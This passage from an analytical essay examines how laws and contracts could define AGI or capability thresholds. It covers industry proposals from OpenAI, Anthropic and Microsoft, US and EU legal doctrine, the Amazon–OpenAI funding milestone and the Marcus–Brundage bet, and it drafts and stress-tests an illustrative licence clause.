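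The measurement also omits the comparison "relative to people". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and OpenAI has not said which score corresponds to human intelligence. The proposed limits would therefore be levels on a scale of text prediction, labeled with names from a scale of intelligence.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a "speed limit" on the same day. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. A waiting period doesn't require measuring capability, except to decide which models count as new and frontier. This also makes it blunt, since the delay is the same whether an advance is small or huge.

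For now, both ideas would rest on agreement between companies. The nearest existing arrangement is a September 2026 accord between the White House and six AI companies. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

### Microsoft's graduated boundaries

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) goes further than OpenAI on enforcement but not as far on measurement. It urges governments to require testing of the models that define the frontier before their release, and to set safety and robustness standards for them. It also calls for "graduated boundaries" for AI that does AI research, with stronger safeguards and limits "as autonomy, capability, and risk increase".

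The executive summary gives no unit for any of those three quantities and no method for combining them. Suppose one system runs experiments alone for a week but only on small models, while another redesigns the training of the largest models but asks a person to approve each step. The first has more autonomy, and the second probably has more capability. A regulator would need a rule for deciding which system faces stricter limits.

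Microsoft's proposal is more specific about consequences. Legislation would give governments powers in advance, which they would use in stages. They could first demand information and testing, then impose safeguards, monitoring and conditions on deployment, and finally restrict computing power or strengthen public control. As in a graded contract, a mistake at the early stages would do little harm, but the last stages would still need a precise threshold because an error there could force a business to close.

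A legislature could combine the scale OpenAI proposed, which sets no thresholds, with the consequences Microsoft proposed, which are not tied to a scale. The resulting law would still be subject to the drift that Ivanov measured.

### When is a statute too vague?

Under the US vagueness doctrine, courts can also strike down a law because it invites arbitrary enforcement, and they judge criminal laws more strictly than economic regulation. In Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a local law that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It reasoned that businesses can be expected to consult the law before acting, and may be able to ask the regulator what the law means. A court would have little sympathy for an AI company with a large legal department that had not asked.

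In Johnson v. United States (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary case of a crime and estimate its risk, instead of looking at what the defendant had done. The Court added that it did not generally doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct.

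A statute that imposed duties on "AGI" would fall between these cases. It would apply to a real system, which helps, but a judge applying a phrase like "could plausibly circumvent human control" would have to imagine what the system might do, which is closer to the exercise that failed in Johnson. If the penalty were a fine for not filing a report, courts might well uphold the statute. If developers could go to prison for building AGI without a licence, courts would be much more likely to strike it down. Requiring proof that the developer knew its system had reached the level would reduce that risk, as would a list of tests or an official body that gives binding answers in advance.

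### Who may fill in the definition?

Legislators can leave the details to an agency, which can hire experts and update the capability test. In the United States, Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court applied that lenient standard again in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), when it upheld a scheme under which a federal agency decides how much telephone companies pay into a fund. A law that told an agency to set capability thresholds at the point where models could materially help someone cause mass casualties would very likely meet the standard. A law that told it to regulate "AGI, as the agency defines it", with no stated purpose, would be at more risk of being struck down.

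Congress would also have to make the delegation explicit. Since Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute merely because the statute is ambiguous, so if Congress used "superintelligence" without defining it, a court would choose the best reading itself. If Congress expressly gave an agency power to define the word, a court would mainly check that the agency had stayed within that power and acted reasonably. The definition that Trump's science adviser was told to draft has no such backing, so it would bind companies only if Congress or an agency with the right powers adopted it.

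In the EU, the legislature must settle the essential elements of a law itself and can delegate only the rest. Accordingly, Parliament and the member states settled the concept of high-impact capabilities in the AI Act and let the Commission change the compute threshold and add benchmarks, though either of them can veto these changes. The Commission could use this power to add a published capability scale as an indicator. Companies would then have an official scale and a body that applies it, which no private contract can create. The threshold might also change while they were training a model.

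## Drafting a clause that can be applied

A drafter doesn't have to use a capability level. The Microsoft–OpenAI agreements used profit and, later, dates, and other contracts rely on public events or lists of tasks. These are all easier to establish than general ability, but they measure something other than general ability.

| Trigger | What it tracks | How a party could game it | How it fails |
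|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Commercial success | Move income or costs between years or related companies | A narrow product could earn enough, while a capable system sold cheaply might not |
| Fixed date | Time | Hold back the best model until the licence has ended | AI may progress much faster or slower than the parties expected |
| Public event, such as a share listing | A decision by the company, its investors or a regulator | Hurry or delay the event | It may happen for reasons unrelated to AI |
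| Named tasks | Ability at those tasks | Train a system for the list | The tasks may be faulty, become easy or leave out important work |

Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a net profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. That is roughly the sum in the "sufficient AGI" test, and nobody took it as a sign of AGI. Conversely, even a developer with highly capable systems could report losses for years if it spent all its income on computing power.

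A cutoff date leaves the least room for dispute. But if a licence covers models released before the end of 2032, the developer has a reason to delay releasing a model finished in October 2032 until January. The parties could instead cover every model whose training began before the cutoff, since computing records would show when training began.

### Amazon's undisclosed milestone

Amazon's 2026 deal to invest in OpenAI made part of the investment depend on secret milestones, a public event and a date. On 27 February Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion at the end of March and committed to a further $35 billion. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Amazon could buy the $35 billion of shares at any time, but had to buy any that remained once OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States. The commitment would lapse at the end of 2028.

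Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026) calls one trigger a "Mandatory Funding Event", but the companies redacted the definition and left only the procedure around it public. OpenAI had two business days to notify Amazon of the event, and Amazon then had five to buy the shares. Late notice would delay the payment, not cancel it. The contract treats both companies as its drafters, so a judge could not interpret an unclear term against either one for having written it. Disputes go to the Delaware courts. The public text names nobody to certify the event, though the redacted passages might.

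The public text does not mention AGI. The suggestion of an AGI condition comes from The Information, which reported during the negotiations that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public. It cited three people who had communicated with OpenAI executives. When the companies announced the deal, OpenAI (2026) referred only to "certain conditions". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) later described the alternative to going public as a technological milestone. That milestone may be AGI, but the final wording may differ from what the three people had heard.

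A remark by Sam Altman does not show whether the milestone was AGI, though GeekWire took it as a sign that it was not. In a television interview transcribed in CNBC's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speak* (2026), the interviewer asked whether any of OpenAI's new transactions had "AGI term limits" like the one in the Microsoft agreement. Altman answered that OpenAI was not doing new deals that "stop when AGI gets reached". A payment that falls due at AGI does not stop a deal, so his answer does not rule out an AGI milestone.

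Amazon had paid everything by the end of July, with $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after it. OpenAI had not listed its shares, and Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026) notes that Amazon's filing does not identify any milestone that released the money. 金融界's *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI，持股约5%，OpenAI估值8520亿美元* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report, states that OpenAI had met neither condition and that Amazon chose to pay early. The contract offers some support for this. A Mandatory Funding Event normally required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, so a first payment of $13.7 billion looks more like a voluntary purchase. (The contract also allowed partial purchases where the law prevented a full one.)

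If that account is right, the milestone never had to be applied. Amazon's fixed price of about $688 a share helps explain why, since a breakthrough that made OpenAI more valuable would also have made Amazon keener to buy. Under the early Microsoft licence, by contrast, one company lost what the other gained. Drafters have much less need of a perfect definition if they can tie the capability milestone to something both sides will want once it happens.

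### Eight tasks out of ten

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, sets out a bet between Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000.

| Task | Whose ability it reflects | What the judges still have to decide |
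|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and know when to laugh | Ordinary adults | How a machine shows that it knows when to laugh |
| Answer questions about a new novel, beyond its literal text | Ordinary adults | Which inferences an ordinary reader would make |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | Ordinary adults | Whether they match the New York Times's obituaries |
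| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adults | How many games count as "almost any" |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Experts | Whom the brief has to persuade |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Experts | How long to look for bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | The best people | How much human editing is "little" |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | The best people | Whose taste counts |
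| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | The best people | Whether a mathematical proof counts as one |
| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | The best people | How much background reading a proof may require |

The pass mark is stricter than it looks, because a system that did everything expected of ordinary adults and experts would succeed at only six tasks and would still need two of the last four. Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence rather than AGI, and a reader of the original post said the same of the tasks involving books, screenplays and discoveries. The objection is fair, but a system could fail two of those three and still pass.

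Marcus and Brundage handled several drafting problems well. They left out physical tasks so the bet would not depend on robots. They ruled out using ten completely separate systems but allowed some tailoring, with around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A panel that both men accept will decide the outcome, and it may consult anyone and take months.

They also had to clarify the terms after publishing them. They added the comparison with New York Times obituaries and narrowed the mathematics task after a mathematician raised concerns. A system now has to convert 20 out of 20 papers, using only results that are already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics or that the judges can trace back to those libraries within a limited number of extra pages. They had not yet chosen the page limit. The 20-out-of-20 rule is also strict, because a system that succeeds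 on 95% of such papers would pass only about 36% of the time.

The panel has not given a verdict, and the deadline is still a year away. According to 0dev's short news summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, Marcus thought GPT-6 Astra met only one or two of the criteria. The public evidence is strongest for two tasks, learning video games and formalising proofs, but it settles neither. The ARC-AGI-3 games that Astra played well are small, and the AGI Society credits it with formalising one proof, of Navier–Stokes, when the task requires 20. Discovering that proof might count towards the Nobel-calibre task, but Astra did not discover it.

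Outsiders can't easily measure how much people helped an AI. In *hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster checking a different list found computer games advertised as made almost entirely with AI, but suspected that people had done more than write one short prompt. A contract that uses the phrase "little or no human involvement" would have to require a log of every instruction and edit.

The bet's most generous term lets the judges credit AI with a task that is technically feasible, even if nobody has tried it. That is sensible for a bet, because a company may have no commercial reason to write a prize-winning screenplay. It would be dangerous in a contract, because a company that lost a licence over a task no system had performed would almost certainly sue. The bet's cost limit would also matter less in a contract, because tailoring a system to all ten tasks would cost about $10 million in computing,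 which is very little to a developer with billions at stake.

### An illustrative clause

Suppose a developer gives a software company the exclusive right to resell its AI systems and wants the exclusivity to end when those systems can do most office work. The parties might agree on the following terms.

1. "The Level" means Level 2, Competent, for general systems in the September 2025 revision of "Levels of AGI". Later revisions do not change it. If this clause and the paper differ, this clause prevails. The parties agree that no system on sale today has reached the Level.
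2. If the Panel finds that a System has reached the Level, the Licensee's exclusivity ends 90 days later. Its ordinary licence continues.
3. A System is one product that the Developer sells, including any models and tools that the product calls on by itself.
4. The test battery covers the 20 fields of office work in the Schedule, which count equally. An independent Institute writes two days of new tasks for each field, including one task that takes a skilled person a full day. Markers do not know whether a person or a System did the work.
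5. The comparison population in each field is 400 people, whom the Institute selects at random from those who have earned their living in it for three years. They may use ordinary software but not generative AI.
6. The System runs with the settings, tools and memory that handled most of its paid work in the previous three months. It has one attempt at each task and no human help, and may cost no more than a person's wages for the same work.
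7. A System passes a field if it outperforms at least 220 of the 400 people and fails if it outperforms 180 or fewer. In between, the Institute repeats the field with new tasks and 1,600 new people, and the System passes if it outperforms at least 840. It reaches the Level if it passes 16 fields.
8. The Panel has five members. Each party appoints two, and those four choose the fifth. The members act as experts, and a finding that the System has reached the Level needs four votes and written reasons.
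9. The Developer supplies the System, records of its paid use and every result from its own tests of similar work. The Licensee supplies its customers' error reports and its own test results. If a party withholds evidence, the Panel may assume that the evidence would have hurt that party's case.
10. Either party may request a test, but only one test may take place in any 12 months. The party that requests it pays for it. The party that says a System has reached the Level must prove it.
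11. The Institute may replace tasks that are faulty, leaked or out of date. It publishes its reasons, and the change applies only to later requests. In the first year, people in each field also complete a reserve set of tasks that no System ever sees. People in later tests complete the same set, and the Institute corrects for any change in their skill by a formula in the Schedule. Only fraud reopens an earlier finding.
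12. This clause lapses on 31 December 2032, when the exclusivity ends in any case.

The margin in item 7 protects the licensee. A system that is exactly at the median in a field has about a 5% chance of passing that field over the two rounds, and it would have to do so in 16 fields. A system that outperforms 60% of workers would pass a field in the first round about 98% of the time. One that outperforms 55% would pass only about half the fields in the first round, but nearly all of the remaining fields in the second. If each person costs $1,000, the first round costs $8 million.

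Item 4 includes a full day's task because success on short tasks doesn't reliably predict success on long ones. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that GPT-6 could complete tasks of up to 12 hours alone at a 50% success rate, but only up to 70 minutes at 80%. Week-long tasks would be an even better test but would more than double the cost.

Item 6 covers the harness. 虎嗅网's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) compares a model to an organism whose genes produce different traits in different surroundings, and proposes that testers plot a model's ability across many set-ups instead of reporting one score. Such a plot would be informative, but a licence needs a single point on it, and the commercially relevant point is the set-up customers pay for.

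The same commentary argues that people's old skills decay once companies reorganise their work around AI. If that happens, bookkeepers working without AI in 2031 may be worse than those of 2026, and a system could reach the Level without improving. The reserve tasks in item 11 are meant to detect this.

The lapse date limits what either side can win. If exclusivity is worth $1 billion a year, ending it at the start of 2029 costs the licensee $4 billion, but ending it at the start of 2032 costs only $1 billion. By then, a settlement would often be cheaper than a long dispute.

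### Running two systems through the clause

System A outperforms at least 250 of the 400 people in 18 fields and 205 in each of the other two. Its 18 passes settle the result, so the Institute need not repeat the two undecided fields. The Panel checks that the Institute followed the rules and reads both sides' evidence. The exclusivity ends 90 days after the Panel's finding.

The licensee might object that System A cannot learn a new job from experience, and that DeepMind's researchers count learning new skills among the abilities a general system needs. A researcher could well agree and conclude that System A is not Competent. The objection fails under the clause, however, because the Schedule contains no separate test of learning and item 1 gives the clause priority over the paper.

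System B is excellent at translation, programming and research, but poor at sales, supervision, project management and teaching. At its "thorough" setting, it passes 14 fields in the first round and fails those four, while two are undecided. In the second round, it outperforms 900 of the 1,600 people in one undecided field and 843 in the other, advising bank customers. It therefore passes both, for a total of 16, the minimum required.

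Some objections to this result have clear answers. The licensee may complain that employers spend more on the four failed fields than on many of the others, but item 4 counts all fields equally. It may also object that System B sends its spreadsheets to a model the developer rents from another company. Item 3 includes that model because the product calls it automatically.

Two questions still need judgement. System B also has a "fast" setting, at which it passes only 12 fields. Customers use "fast" for most requests, but "thorough" accounts for most of the hours the system works. Item 6 refers to the settings that handled "most of its paid work" and does not specify whether to count requests or hours. The outcome depends on which is counted, and the test results cannot settle that.

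The parties could correct that sentence before signing if they noticed the problem. But a developer that knew the rule could then set its prices to steer customers towards the setting it wanted tested, and the Panel would have to decide whether those prices were genuine.

The second question is about marking. System B passed the banking field by three people out of 1,600. If the markers disagreed about whether some of its advice was too cautious, a slightly different marking guide could have reversed the result. The Panel can check whether the markers followed the guide, but it has no correct answer to compare the advice with.

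The finding needs four votes, so it fails if both of the licensee's appointees vote against System B. The developer can request another test a year later, probably with a better system. If the rejection was wrong, the developer would lose about a year of sales through other companies, which is substantial but far less than the loss of a whole licence.

### How much of the scale is left?

The clause takes from DeepMind's scale the comparison with skilled adults, the 50th percentile threshold, and the requirement that a system reach it across most of a wide range of non-physical work. The parties had to supply everything else, including what "most" and "wide" mean. They chose 16 out of 20 fields, but nothing in the scale supports 16 over 14 or 18.

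A drafter could delete the reference to "Levels of AGI" from item 1, define the Level as passing 16 fields, and get the same result for both systems. The clause is now a list of named tasks with a human comparison. It resembles the Marcus–Brundage bet more than a general scale, although its fields are ordinary jobs and its judges have much less discretion.

Keeping the reference to the scale has some value. Neither party wrote the scale, so it gave them a neutral starting point for negotiation, and the reference records what the test is meant to approximate. If the Institute has to replace an outdated field, it can check whether the new one keeps the range of work wide. If the parties later want a second consequence at the 90th percentile, they can use the same battery with a larger human sample.

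The reference also carries a risk, because a party that dislikes a result can search the paper for a sentence that supports its case, as System A's licensee did. A cautious drafter would move the scale from the operative definition to the contract's opening statement of purpose. The word "AGI" would then appear only in the title of the cited paper. A finding under the clause would end the exclusivity without committing the developer to saying it had built AGI, which could matter if a statute later attached duties to AGI.
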